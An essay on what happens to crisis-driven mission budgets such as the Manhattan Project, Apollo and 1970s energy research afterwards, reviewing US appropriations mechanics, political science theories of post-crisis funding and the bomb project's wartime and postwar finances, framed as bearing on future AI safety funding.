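# What happens to mission budgets after the crisis that started them, and what this suggests for AI safety funding

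## How mission budgets are granted, renewed and measured

A mission budget is public money that a government grants for one stated goal, in amounts well above the ordinary growth of the spending agency's budget. Governments tend to grant this money after a triggering crisis, which is an event or threat, such as a war, a rival's success or an oil embargo, that persuades politicians to pay. What happens to the money after the crisis matters to anyone who wants a government to fund decades of protection against a danger that has not yet struck, as with the safety of advanced artificial intelligence.

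Most discussions start with two American programmes. The Manhattan Project (1942–1946) was the secret effort to build an atomic bomb. Scientists had warned that Germany might be building one, and President Franklin D. Roosevelt approved the project after the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the Second World War. It cost about $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time, and the United States dropped two of its bombs on Japan in August 1945. The Apollo programme (1960–1973) was the effort by NASA, the US space agency, to land astronauts on the Moon. Congress agreed to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. The first crew landed in July 1969 and the sixth and last in December 1972.

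In 2009, the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, compared the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program with the federal energy technology research that expanded after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 (*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*).

### From a law to a payment

The US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, a law in which Congress provides a sum for a purpose. Mission money normally goes through four stages on its way out of the Treasury. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, explains them in a plain-language guide.

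Congress first passes an authorization, a law that creates or continues a programme and sets its terms. This law may contain the phrase "there is authorized to be appropriated", followed by a sum, but the agency cannot spend any of it until Congress passes a further law, the appropriation. An appropriation can also serve as the authorization where none exists. It gives the agency budget authority, which is permission to commit the government to payments up to a limit. The agency then incurs an obligation, a binding commitment such as a signed contract. When the government pays, the payment is called an outlay. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Appropriations Acts* (2002), Congress provides $3 billion for ships; the department may sign contracts up to that amount, and the outlay occurs when the shipbuilder cashes the government's cheque.

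Budget authority expires if an agency does not commit it within the period Congress set, and Congress can cancel unused authority earlier through a rescission.

Appropriations, obligations and outlays for one programme can peak at different times, because a shipyard may receive its last payment years after Congress votes the money. A cut that Congress makes this year therefore reaches the outlay figures only gradually, and anyone who relies on outlays alone will date a loss of political support too late.

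Some federal spending mostly bypasses this yearly process. For Social Security, Medicare and similar benefits, the rules that decide who receives what also determine how much the government spends. The Congressional Budget Office calls this mandatory spending. It grew from about 30% of federal outlays in the early 1970s to about 60% in recent years, while discretionary spending, which Congress sets through appropriation acts, fell from 60% to 30%. Missions like Apollo are discretionary, so they stop unless Congress passes a new law to fund them, whereas a pension system keeps paying until Congress changes the law.

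### Why the question comes back every year

Congress decides discretionary spending through twelve regular appropriation bills for each fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September. Unless a bill expressly grants a longer period, it provides one-year money, which the agency must commit before the fiscal year ends. Congress can also grant multi-year money, which has a later fixed deadline, or no-year money, which stays available until the agency has spent it. *Appropriations Duration of Availability* (Aherne, 2024) explains that agency salaries typically get one-year money, while long construction projects often get money that lasts longer.

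Multi-year money protects an agency less than its name implies. Aherne points out that Congress often still grants it year by year. An agency with five-year funds can plan around what it already has and keep some work going when other agencies close for lack of money, but it has no claim on next year's instalment.

Each instalment of a mission's budget has to pass several stages of approval. Lee (2024), in *The Nuclear Option*, a paper on construction at the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads, explains that the agency usually ranks its own projects against each other, often over many months, before the White House budget office and Congress decide on the request. A mission can lose money at any stage by ranking below something else, without anyone voting to end it. A programme with 14 fiscal years of spending, like Apollo, goes through this about 14 times, and before long the decisions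 are up to presidents and legislators who had no part in the first one. The Manhattan Project partly escaped this because the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944 without knowing what it was for, an arrangement few peacetime missions could expect.

When Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly last year's rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) counted at least one in all but three of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025. Since fiscal 1998, these laws have covered some or all of the government for an average of 118 days a year. They typically forbid agencies to start activities that were not funded the year before. Congress has to write each exception, which it calls an anomaly, into the law.

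A stopgap of this kind affects missions differently depending on their stage. A mission that is winding down loses nothing, one that needs far more money this year than last falls behind its plan, and one that exists only on paper cannot begin. In autumn 2026, for example, a continuing resolution was due to run out on 11 December with the regular bills unfinished. The government had already gone through two partial shutdowns that year (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The White House asked for another resolution to 31 March, with a list of exceptions for programmes that the administration said could not comfortably run for several more months on the previous year's terms. The list included $2 billion more for Artemis, NASA's present Moon programme, according to *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin.

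### Three measures of size

Dollars from 1944 and 1966 mean little side by side, so comparisons use one of three measures. Constant dollars restate every year's spending in the prices of a single year, and they serve best for asking what a programme cost. The share of federal outlays relates the programme to everything else the government was paying for, which is nearer to a measure of political priority. The share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of all goods and services that a country produces in a year) relates it to the country's means. The Congressional Research Service's comparison of 2009 has all three:

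| Programme | Total, 2008 dollars | Fiscal years | Average per year | Share of federal outlays, peak year | Share of GDP, peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy technology research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy technology research, high years only, 1975–1980 | $40 billion | 6 | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

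Energy research has the largest total but the smallest peak. Its total comes from 35 years of moderate spending, which matched Apollo's average in six of those years. Programs can also rank differently by share of GDP and share of the federal budget. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4% of GDP, but Apollo's peak share of the federal budget was more than twice as large, because the government was spending a far larger part of national income during the war.

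All of these figures are approximate. For Apollo, the Congressional Research Service started from $19.4 billion in the prices of the time. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* uses NASA's original budget documents and adds $5.2 billion of facilities, salaries and overhead to a direct cost of $20.6 billion, for a total of $25.8 billion. It converts this to $309 billion in 2025 dollars using NASA's own price index for aerospace projects. That is about three times the $98 billion in the table, and inflation after 2008 explains only part of the gap.

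The Manhattan row has a different weakness, which is that sources disagree about the project's peak year. The Congressional Research Service places it in 1946, and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* places it in 1944. Both rely on the same official history, but 1944 is much more plausible. Brookings counts $1.89 billion through 1945, which leaves only about $0.3 billion of the $2.2 billion total for 1946, less than the five-year average. The peak shares for the bomb are therefore best read as rough magnitudes.

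Still, the general pattern is clear. The Congressional Research Service found that in each of the three cases, "a rapid increase in funding was followed by a rapid decline."

### Three ways for a crisis to pass

Mission budgets can follow similar curves for different reasons. A crisis may pass because the threat is gone, or because the government has reached the goal it set in response, even if the threat remains. Public and political attention may also move elsewhere while the threat is unchanged.

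When a threat disappears, a sensible government would want to cut the budget, so the cut should not count as a failure of will. Energy research comes closest to this case. A recession curbed demand, oil prices had fallen markedly by 1986, and most of the government's energy research budgets shrank steadily through the 1980s. Apollo is the clearest case of a mission reaching its goal. NASA's budget proposal of 1973 stated that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no more money for it, although the Soviet Union was still a rival. Such a definite goal makes a programme easier to win support for and easier to close. Energy research had no such end point, since it pursued diverse supplies, commercial success and a cleaner environment together, and these goals sometimes conflicted.

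Lost attention is the hardest of the three to establish, because no agency announces it. A sign of it is a danger that persists or returns while its funding does not. Energy research may be an example too. Oil prices rose substantially from 2004 to 2008, but by mid-2009 energy research funding had not grown as it did in the late 1970s. This evidence is tentative because Congress had not yet finished its appropriations for 2009 and 2010.

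The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. The Department of Energy's official history (2010) dates the end of that fear to 1944, when an Allied mission called ALSOS found that Germany had made little progress toward a weapon. The project did not slow down, because the United States was still at war. In August 1945 the project reached its goal within days of the war's end, so the steep fall in spending that followed does not by itself show which of the two caused it.

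### The normal rise and fall of project spending

A mission's budget can also fall while the crisis continues and every politician still supports the mission, because spending on a large engineering project peaks before the project reaches its goal. The project costs little while a small team draws up plans, most while factories, test stands and thousands of workers are busy at once, and less again while a smaller group assembles and tests the result.

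Cost analysts have put this into formulas. One family, the "beta curve", came out of NASA's Johnson Space Center in the 1960s, and Bitten, Emmons and Freaner (2008), in *In Search of the Optimal Funding Profile*, set it out in a study of 40 robotic space missions. If T is the fraction of the schedule that has passed, the fraction of the total cost spent so far is

C(T) = 10T²(1 − T)²(A + BT) + T⁴(5 − 4T)

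where A and B are numbers that planners choose to shift the money earlier or later. With A = 0 and B = 1 the project spends half its money in half its time. Applied to a five-year project, that setting gives yearly shares of roughly 6%, 26%, 36.5%, 26% and 6%. In its last year, with nothing wrong and everyone in favour, the project gets about a sixth of what it got at the peak. Even the latest-spending setting in the paper, which leaves four fifths of the money for the second half, reaches its maximum of 39% in the fourth year and drops to 25% in the fifth.

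The Manhattan Project followed the same pattern. Its spending had reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, when the uranium and plutonium plants were in trouble and nobody could promise a bomb before the end of the war. Employment peaked in June 1944, thirteen months before the first test, according to figures in the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013). Accounts reproduced by Brookings show that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, and the separate line for research and development together took less than 8% of the money through 1945. Most of the rest went on plants and the materials to run them, so employment fell as the plants were finished and the builders left.

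Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and The Planetary Society attributes the early peak in spending on rockets and spacecraft to the same classic cost curve. It also calls the level of spending unsustainable and notes that NASA's whole budget fell sharply from its mid-1960s peak. One project's cost curve cannot explain the fall in the whole budget. An agency's total stays level only if spending on new projects rises as spending on the old one falls. Because that fall begins years before the goal is reached, someone has to approve and fund the follow-on programme while the first mission is still unfinished. The lack of a follow-on programme is therefore better evidence of lost support than a fall in one project's spending.

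Delay is another sign that a project is being underfunded rather than tapering normally. In Lee's hypothetical example, a project planned for 2024 to 2034 ranks below others and receives less than its normal funding profile in 2025–2029, which pushes work into later years and puts the completion date at risk. But Lee acknowledges that her normal profile comes from finished projects that had also been cut and delayed, so the profile analysts treat as natural partly reflects politics.

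## What political science predicts about funding after a crisis

Several theories from political science and economics bear on why politicians pay for a successor to one mission and not to another, which a project's cost curve does not explain. Most were developed to explain something broader, such as public interest in pollution or the growth of the British state. Some imply that spending drops back to about its old level after a crisis, and others that it settles at a higher one. In policy feedback theory, the outcome depends on who gains from the programme.

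### Attention that fades

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans rarely pay close attention to any one domestic problem for long, even a continuing problem of crucial importance. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, reprints his account of its five stages:

1. **Pre-problem stage.** A bad condition exists and may alarm some experts, but the public has not noticed it.
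2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, or something else, alarm the public, which also believes that society can solve the problem fairly quickly.
3. **Realizing the cost of significant progress.** People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and also sacrifices by large groups, some of whom benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. **Gradual decline of intense public interest.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid a threatening subject and others get bored, while a newer problem competes for their attention.
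5. **Post-problem stage.** The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs did not chart budgets, but if money follows public attention, his stages imply that Congress votes large sums in the second stage, hesitates as the cost becomes clear, and lets the budget shrink as voters lose interest. The budget would not fall to zero, because Downs expected the agencies and programmes created in the second stage to outlive the public's interest almost always. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty and still existed in 1972, with far less money than it would have needed to reduce poverty decisively. Congress replaced it with a successor agency in 1975 and closed that one in 1981, though Head Start, a preschool programme that the office had launched, survived in another department.

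Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to harm a minority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and to lack intrinsic excitement or to have lost it. The race to the Moon fits this description poorly. Protection against a disaster that has not yet happened fits the last condition well, since there is little to show on television between incidents, but it has no suffering minority to keep public attention on it.

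Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in the structure of the US federal government. They coded 2,071 changes to federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982 as initiations (new bodies), successions (one body replacing another with a similar task) or terminations (closures with no replacement). Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, such as the 1940s for defence, the 1960s for welfare and the 1970s for energy. In five areas where they could compare the years before and after a peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards.

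This supports Downs's claim that problems keep some of the attention they have won, but the support is uneven. Transport, one of the five areas, peaked in the 1960s. It had 20 changes in the ten years before that decade and 22 in the twelve and a half years after it, so its yearly rate fell slightly. The data also count reorganisations, not money. Peters and Hogwood avoided budgets partly because benefit programmes grow automatically as more people qualify, but that objection hardly applies to mission budgets.

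They also concluded that wars and energy crises do not go through Downs's cycle the way his domestic issues do. The public could not get bored with the Second World War while it was going on, and some defence organisations closed after it because nobody needed them any more. Downs's theory would be in doubt if a mission's budget stayed near its peak for years after the public lost interest, or fell while public interest was still at its height.

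### Windows and the events that open them

The political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments take up a proposal at one moment and not another. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it in a guide to later research, identifies three streams that flow separately most of the time: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the national mood. Occasionally the streams come together in a policy window, an often brief opportunity to attach a ready proposal to a pressing problem.

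Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, draws on Kingdon to list some reasons a window can close: the problem seems to be fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. An open window does not guarantee a decision. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* treats the step from agenda to adoption as a separate problem with its own failures.

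Kingdon's theory concerns decisions, so it explains little about how much money a programme gets in its eighth year. It does imply that a mission's first grant comes through the window the crisis opened, while the follow-on programme, as a new proposal, needs its own window. If planners have no follow-on ready while the first window is open, they have to wait for another problem or a change of government. Funding should therefore rise once, with no second rise until another window opens. Large follow-on funding with no new problem or political turnover would count against this. The test is weaker than it sounds, because analysts tend to identify windows after a proposal has passed, and there is usually some political change near any date.

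In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined how policy windows can be opened by focusing events, which are sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a public problem. His cases were earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article by Birkland and Schwaeble, adds that these events are rare and harmful, can reveal both present and future damage, and mobilise groups that want to correct the failures behind them. People who hope for a "warning shot" in AI are hoping for an event of this kind. The Soviet flight that preceded Apollo injured nobody, so it fits the definition only if lost national prestige counts as harm.

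Disasters that look equally serious can have very different effects on policy. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil on the coast of Alaska in 1989, and public outrage at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. Birkland found that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and opinion on nuclear power was already polarised. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) attributes such differences to the type of event and to the make-up of the policy community, meaning the officials, experts and interest groups who regularly work on a problem.

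The policy community also affects whether anyone remembers the event. In Birkland's comparison, an organised group of scientists and engineers pressed for earthquake prevention between disasters, while hurricanes had no group as strong. His later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), distinguishes learning from attention and counts a policy change as evidence of learning only if it could plausibly reduce the harm that the event revealed. Hearings and emergency money do not meet that test. Without people whose job is to remind policymakers of the lesson, the next government may have to learn it again from another disaster. Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis have modelled statistically how politicians learn from rare events.

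Birkland's work suggests that budgets spike after each event, then fall more slowly where a professional community exists to defend the money. It also allows for change that comes only after several events, when groups revive proposals that failed the first time. If a highly visible disaster in a well-organised field brought no extra money or legislation, that would be evidence against it.

### Long stability and sudden jumps

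Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), tried to explain why most policies barely change from year to year while a few change enormously, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Politicians receive far more information than they can use, so they leave most subjects to small groups of specialised committees, agencies and interest groups, which make modest adjustments. Occasionally a subject reaches the president and the whole of Congress. People who had no say before then join in, the specialists can no longer protect the old arrangement, and policy can change a great deal in a short time. When the leaders turn to something else, a new group of specialists takes over and runs the new arrangement with as little outside attention as the old one received.

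In punctuated equilibrium theory, a budget jumps after a crisis and then stays roughly where it landed until another jump, up or down. In Downs's cycle a programme suffers when people stop thinking about it, but Baumgartner and Jones's theory implies that it may be safest then, because nobody with the power to cut it deeply is looking at it. The American budget process gives some support to each view. Because Congress appropriates money yearly, a mission can suffer if legislators lose interest, but continuing resolutions can keep funding it without any debate on its merits.

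A steady decline in funding over many years, beyond what the cost curve explains, would be hard to reconcile with Baumgartner and Jones's theory. A long flat stretch followed by one abrupt cut would be hard to reconcile with Downs's.

### Spending that stays above its old level

*The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), by the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman, showed that government spending rose from 9% of gross national product in 1890 to 37% in 1955. In their chart, spending peaks around wars or preparations for war and levels off between the peaks, with each plateau higher than the last.

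Peacock and Wiseman argued that in quiet times citizens may want more public services than they are willing to pay for, and their idea of a tolerable tax rate changes little. During a major war they accept taxes they would have refused before, and many of the new taxes remain afterwards because it is "harder to get the saddle on the horse than to keep it there." Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect. They also described an inspection effect, in which people notice their society's defects because of a crisis. In Britain, wartime bombing forced the state to replace voluntary hospital services, and the National Health Service grew out of that and out of public demand for the state to keep providing care.

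Peacock and Wiseman checked whether costs left over from past wars, such as pensions and interest on war debt, could account for the plateaus. The pattern remained when they removed these items, and then peacetime defence too. They did not claim to have found a law, and conceded that spending just before the First World War was growing fast enough to have reached roughly its 1955 share without any war. The Depression of the 1930s caused no lasting displacement in Britain, although it seemed to in the United States. The evidence on wars also varies by country. According to *Public Expenditure*, a textbook that draws on work by the economist Richard Musgrave, the effect was brief in Britain and West Germany after the two world wars and weaker in the United States.

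The displacement effect concerns total government spending. If a state closes its munitions factories after a war but keeps the wartime taxes and spends them on hospitals, that fits the theory, even though every wartime mission has lost its funding. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether a particular mission will last, only that the government may have more to spend after the crisis.

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, broadened the idea in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of crises and the growth of American government. In his "ratchet", government grows steadily in normal times, expands fast in a crisis, stays large for a while, shrinks when the crisis ends, and then resumes normal growth from a higher base. Higgs offered two mechanisms. During the crisis, officials prefer methods that hide the cost from voters, such as conscription and price controls, over taxes, whose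 cost is easy to see. Afterward, many people have grown used to the new powers or have built careers or made profits from them, and beliefs about what government may properly do have changed.

Some lasting effects of the ratchet never appear in a budget. Congress gave the president power over dealings in gold and foreign currency in 1917 as a war measure, and Franklin Roosevelt used the same law in 1933 to close the banks. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complains that economists test his idea on spending alone and overlook its effects on institutions and beliefs. He points to the men who served in the War Department in the 1940s, took its contacts and attitudes back to law offices and universities, and influenced foreign policy from there for decades. His complaint is fair, but counting such effects makes the theory hard to refute, because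 one can nearly always find some institutional trace of a great crisis.

For spending, at least, Higgs gave a usable standard, which compares the budget with the level ordinary growth would have reached by then, rather than its level before the crisis. Suppose an agency spends $1 billion a year on a subject and its budget normally grows by 3% a year. A crisis raises the budget to $5 billion in the fifth year, and by the twelfth it has settled at $2 billion. The budget has doubled, but ordinary growth would have brought it to $1.43 billion anyway. The agency has kept $0.57 billion above the trend, about 15% of the $3.84 billion the crisis had added at the peak.

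That 15% could fit both Higgs's ratchet and Downs's account, in which programmes survive at a low level after the public has moved on. The two theories therefore clearly conflict only when the retained share is large or close to zero.

### Programmes that create their own defenders

Policy feedback theory would explain why one budget keeps 15% and another 80% by differences in the programmes themselves. The political scientist Paul Pierson gave a general account of the theory in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), which described two main ways that policies change politics. First, policies give people resources and incentives, so a company with a contract has a reason to lobby and the money to do it. Second, they give people information and cues about how to see the political world. A retired worker who gets a monthly pension knows what the government does for her and would notice a cut at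 once.

These effects can build on each other over time. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied the economic idea of increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. Workers train for a programme, towns grow around its plants and other agencies make plans that depend on its results, so closing it becomes harder each year. A programme can also create opponents by overrunning its budget or imposing visible losses on an organised group.

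Eric Patashnik, another political scientist, showed in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that passing a reform often doesn't secure it. His two conditions for a lasting reform were that it should break up the old structure of power and that people should make investments they would lose if it were reversed. Airline deregulation in 1978 met both conditions and lasted. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and the airlines invested heavily in new networks, which gave them a stake in the new system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but Congress added new breaks over the following years. The act's benefits were spread thinly across taxpayers, and few groups had reorganised around a simpler tax code.

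A mission with a definite end point may gain little lasting support from either mechanism that Pierson described. Contractors and their districts gain a great deal, but only while the work lasts, and they may lobby for any replacement contract rather than for the mission's purpose. The wider public may be proud of the result but receive nothing that would stop if the funding did. Programs that protect people have the further problem that their beneficiaries do not know who they are, because nobody can point to the accident that an inspector prevented.

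Even a programme with defenders can be cut. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, Pierson's book on welfare cuts in the United States and Britain catalogues tactics for overcoming their resistance. Governments hid or postponed the losses, set some recipients against others, and compensated the groups that the public liked best. A mission's opponents can similarly stretch its schedule instead of cancelling it.

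The theory predicts that funding will level off at a high level where a strong constituency remains after the first goal is met, and collapse where none does. A well-defended programme that quickly lost most of its money would count against the theory, as would a programme with no organised beneficiaries that lasted for decades. Researchers have to measure the constituency before they look at the outcome, because if they infer strong support from a programme's survival, the theory will fit every case and can't be tested.

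### The predictions side by side

| Theory | What drives the money | Budget after the crisis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | Public interest, which declines as people learn the cost | Falls as interest falls, to a low level above zero | Money stays near its peak long after interest has gone, or falls while interest is high |
| Policy windows (Kingdon) | A brief match of problem, proposal and politics | One rise; no large follow-on until another window opens | Large follow-on money without any new problem or political change |
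| Focusing events (Birkland) | Visible harm, and groups ready to act on it | A spike after each event, with a longer tail where experts are organised | No response to a visible disaster in a well-organised field |
| Punctuated equilibrium (Baumgartner and Jones) | Attention from the top of government | Holds at the new level until another jump, up or down | A steady slide over many years, beyond the cost curve |
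| Displacement effect (Peacock and Wiseman) | Greater tolerance for taxes | Total spending keeps a higher share of national income; any one mission may end | The total returns to its old share |
| Ratchet (Higgs) | Institutions and beliefs left by the crisis | Falls part of the way and stays above the old trend | Both spending and government powers return to trend |
| Policy feedback (Pierson, Patashnik) | Groups that gain from the programme and know it | A high plateau with a strong constituency, a collapse without one | A strongly defended programme collapses, or an undefended one lasts |

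More than one row can be true of the same mission. Funding may arrive during a policy window, a constituency may then protect some of it, and total spending may stay high whatever happens to the mission. A fall in spending is not enough to support any of the rows, because it could come from the normal cost curve or from the end of the threat.

### What the theories leave open

These works don't specify how long a window stays open. Downs wrote that the length of each stage in his cycle depends on the issue, and Kingdon's followers say only that windows are short. Peters and Hogwood grouped their data by decade, which is too coarse to show whether a surge lasted one year or six. The length matters for a mission because public alarm that lasts eighteen months may cover only one or two rounds of appropriations, while a ten-year programme needs about ten.

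The height of the plateau is just as uncertain. Higgs required only that spending stay above trend, so keeping 5% of the increase would fit his theory as well as keeping 80%. Feedback theory ranks programmes by the strength of their support but doesn't estimate how much money that support secures. Larkey, Stolp and Winer, who surveyed theories of government growth, pointed out that whether government has grown, and by how much, depends on whether one counts spending as a share of the economy, real spending or public employees. For a mission, the answer also depends on whether one measures the project, the agency or the whole field of work, because a project can end on schedule while its agency keeps half of the increase.

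Most of the theories also start from crises that produced a response. Alarms that led to no programme leave few budget records, so studies of crises that did lead to one can suggest what happens to funding after Congress grants it, but not how often a shock of a given size leads to any funding.

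## The Manhattan Project before and after the end of the war

Most theories about budgets after a crisis assume that voters or legislators know what they are paying for. Almost none of them knew about the Manhattan Project until the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The project therefore shows how large a budget can grow during a crisis without public debate, and what happens to the money once the war is over and the project is public.

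### How officials obtained the money

In *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942), the president told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research, that time was "very much of the essence" and that the War Department could take over the work if it guaranteed absolute secrecy. Bush did not want to ask Congress for the money. He told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend such a request before an appropriations committee. Alex Wellerstein, who quotes Bush in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, explains that all the early funding came from special sums that Roosevelt could spend at his own discretion.

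Estimates of the project's cost kept rising. The first was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bush guessed $400 million when he asked Roosevelt to approve a larger effort. The plan Roosevelt approved on 28 December 1942 itemized $500 million, according to a history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific documents. The final cost was about 15 times the first estimate, although that estimate covered fewer years. Very few members of Congress knew enough to hold anyone to the earlier figures.

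Once the Army ran the project, the money came from ordinary military appropriations. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, described the method to his superior, Henry Stimson, in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). The project drew on appropriations to the Army Corps of Engineers and on a fund Patterson controlled, called "Expediting Production". When the War Department asked for more, Patterson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, told a House subcommittee in closed session that the requests were so large because of a secret project.

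By early 1944 the project needed more money than officials could divert in this way. The journalist Catie Edmondson, who reconstructed the episode for the *New York Times*, describes how they got it from Congress in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Stimson and Bush met a few leaders of each chamber, and Marshall came to the House meeting to lend his prestige. An official called one senator an hour beforehand and warned him not to tell even his staff where he was going. The leaders agreed to put $800 million under "expediting production" and to discourage questions. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no discussion of the item. In the hearings, members asked about things like the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air force.

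About eight legislators knew what the money was for, while more than 500 did not. Senator Elmer Thomas, who attended the Senate meeting, recalled in a memoir how astonished he was to hear about a single bomb of such power. The Congressional Research Service, relying on the project's director, General Leslie Groves, and others, therefore overstates the leaders' ignorance when it describes those who gave this "blank check" as completely in the dark.

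### The fear of an investigation

The project had about 120,000 workers, which made it hard to hide from the politicians who represented them. Patterson wrote that members of Congress had heard from constituents about waste and expensive housing, and that he saw "growing restlessness and impatience" among the members. Harry Truman's Senate committee on wartime waste had decided to visit the plutonium works in Washington State, but the War Department refused. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan who often inspected military sites, had agreed to put off a visit.

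In February 1945 the Army ran short of "Expediting Production" money and asked another House subcommittee for permission to transfer funds from elsewhere. Patterson told the subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several other questions. Its members raised no objection, but Engel, who sat on a different subcommittee, told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on items such as land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel and a few colleagues eventually toured the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

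Within days of Patterson's memorandum, James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, sent Roosevelt a similar warning in a memorandum of 3 March 1945. He noted that the committees had cooperated in secret hearings and might continue to do so while the war lasted, but he expected a harsh investigation if the project failed. He proposed that a few outside scientists review the work. Byrnes thus thought officials would have to justify Congress's wartime support with a working weapon. The successful test of July 1945 showed that the project was not "an expensive failure" (Anders 1988, *Who Approved the Trinity Test*). Nobody can know how Congress would have reacted if the bomb had failed or come a year after the war.

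### The fall in spending and staff

Spending had begun to fall a year before the war ended. According to a reader of Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, who cites the official history, monthly spending peaked in August 1944. Patterson's figure supports this. If the project had cost $1.2 billion by mid-February 1945 and Brookings's total of $1.89 billion by the end of December, it spent about $66 million a month in between, compared with $100 million a month in mid-1944. The federal fiscal year then began on 1 July, so August 1944 fell in fiscal 1945. The Congressional Research Service's date of 1946 for the peak is therefore almost certainly wrong, whether it means the fiscal or the calendar year.

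Construction was behind this early peak. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates from the official accounts that 73% of the money through 1945 went to plant, which probably means building and equipping the sites. The remaining $508 million went to operations, probably the daily cost of running the sites.

The workforce, which had peaked at 125,310, fell for a second time after the war ended. It lost more than 10,000 people in September 1945, many of them plant operators at Oak Ridge, and kept shrinking until late 1946. Wellerstein attributes the decline to postwar uncertainty and "the dithering of Congress". Congress did not decide who would own the plants until August 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act gave them to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took over on 1 January 1947, and the Senate then argued until 9 April over whether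 to confirm the commissioners.

The weapons programme had produced little in the interval. In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled, according to an official history in the document collection of ICAAD, a human rights group. At Oak Ridge, scientists worked in crumbling temporary buildings, and some talked of resigning. By March 1948 the Commission still had not chosen an architect-engineer for the new laboratory it had promised there. Other laboratories, such as Argonne near Chicago, had good prospects by then, and *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, calls Oak Ridge "a dark spot in an otherwise bright picture".

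Their financial appendix lists the atomic energy programme's spending by fiscal year. The categories changed over time, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

| Fiscal year (July to June) | Total spending | Change on previous year | Of which plant construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | $318 million | – | $59 million |
| 1948 | $463 million | +45% | $134 million |
| 1949 | $632 million | +37% | $256 million |
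| 1950 | $671 million | +6% | $256 million |
| 1951 | $954 million | +42% | $459 million |
| 1952 | $1,766 million | +85% | $1,082 million |

Spending in fiscal 1947 averaged about $27 million a month, roughly a quarter of the 1944 peak. Nearly all of the drop was in construction. Excluding construction at the plants and in the workers' towns, the programme still spent about $243 million that year. Wartime operating costs totalled $508 million. If most of that was spent in 1944 and 1945, when the plants began running, operating costs were about $250 million a year, almost the same as in fiscal 1947 before adjusting for inflation. The government kept paying to run its existing facilities, though the staff and buildings deteriorated, and it started no major new production plant for about two years.

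### Wartime urgency or a new rival

The budget may have depended partly on wartime urgency. Patterson told the subcommittee that the project was most important to winning the war, and Byrnes doubted that the secret hearings could continue after it ended. The war itself mattered more than the original danger, since the project continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed, when, as Makhijani notes, Japan was the only target left. The loss of urgency also explains why new building stopped, since there was no agreed reason to start any in 1946. But urgency does not explain why a quarter of the peak budget continued after the war.

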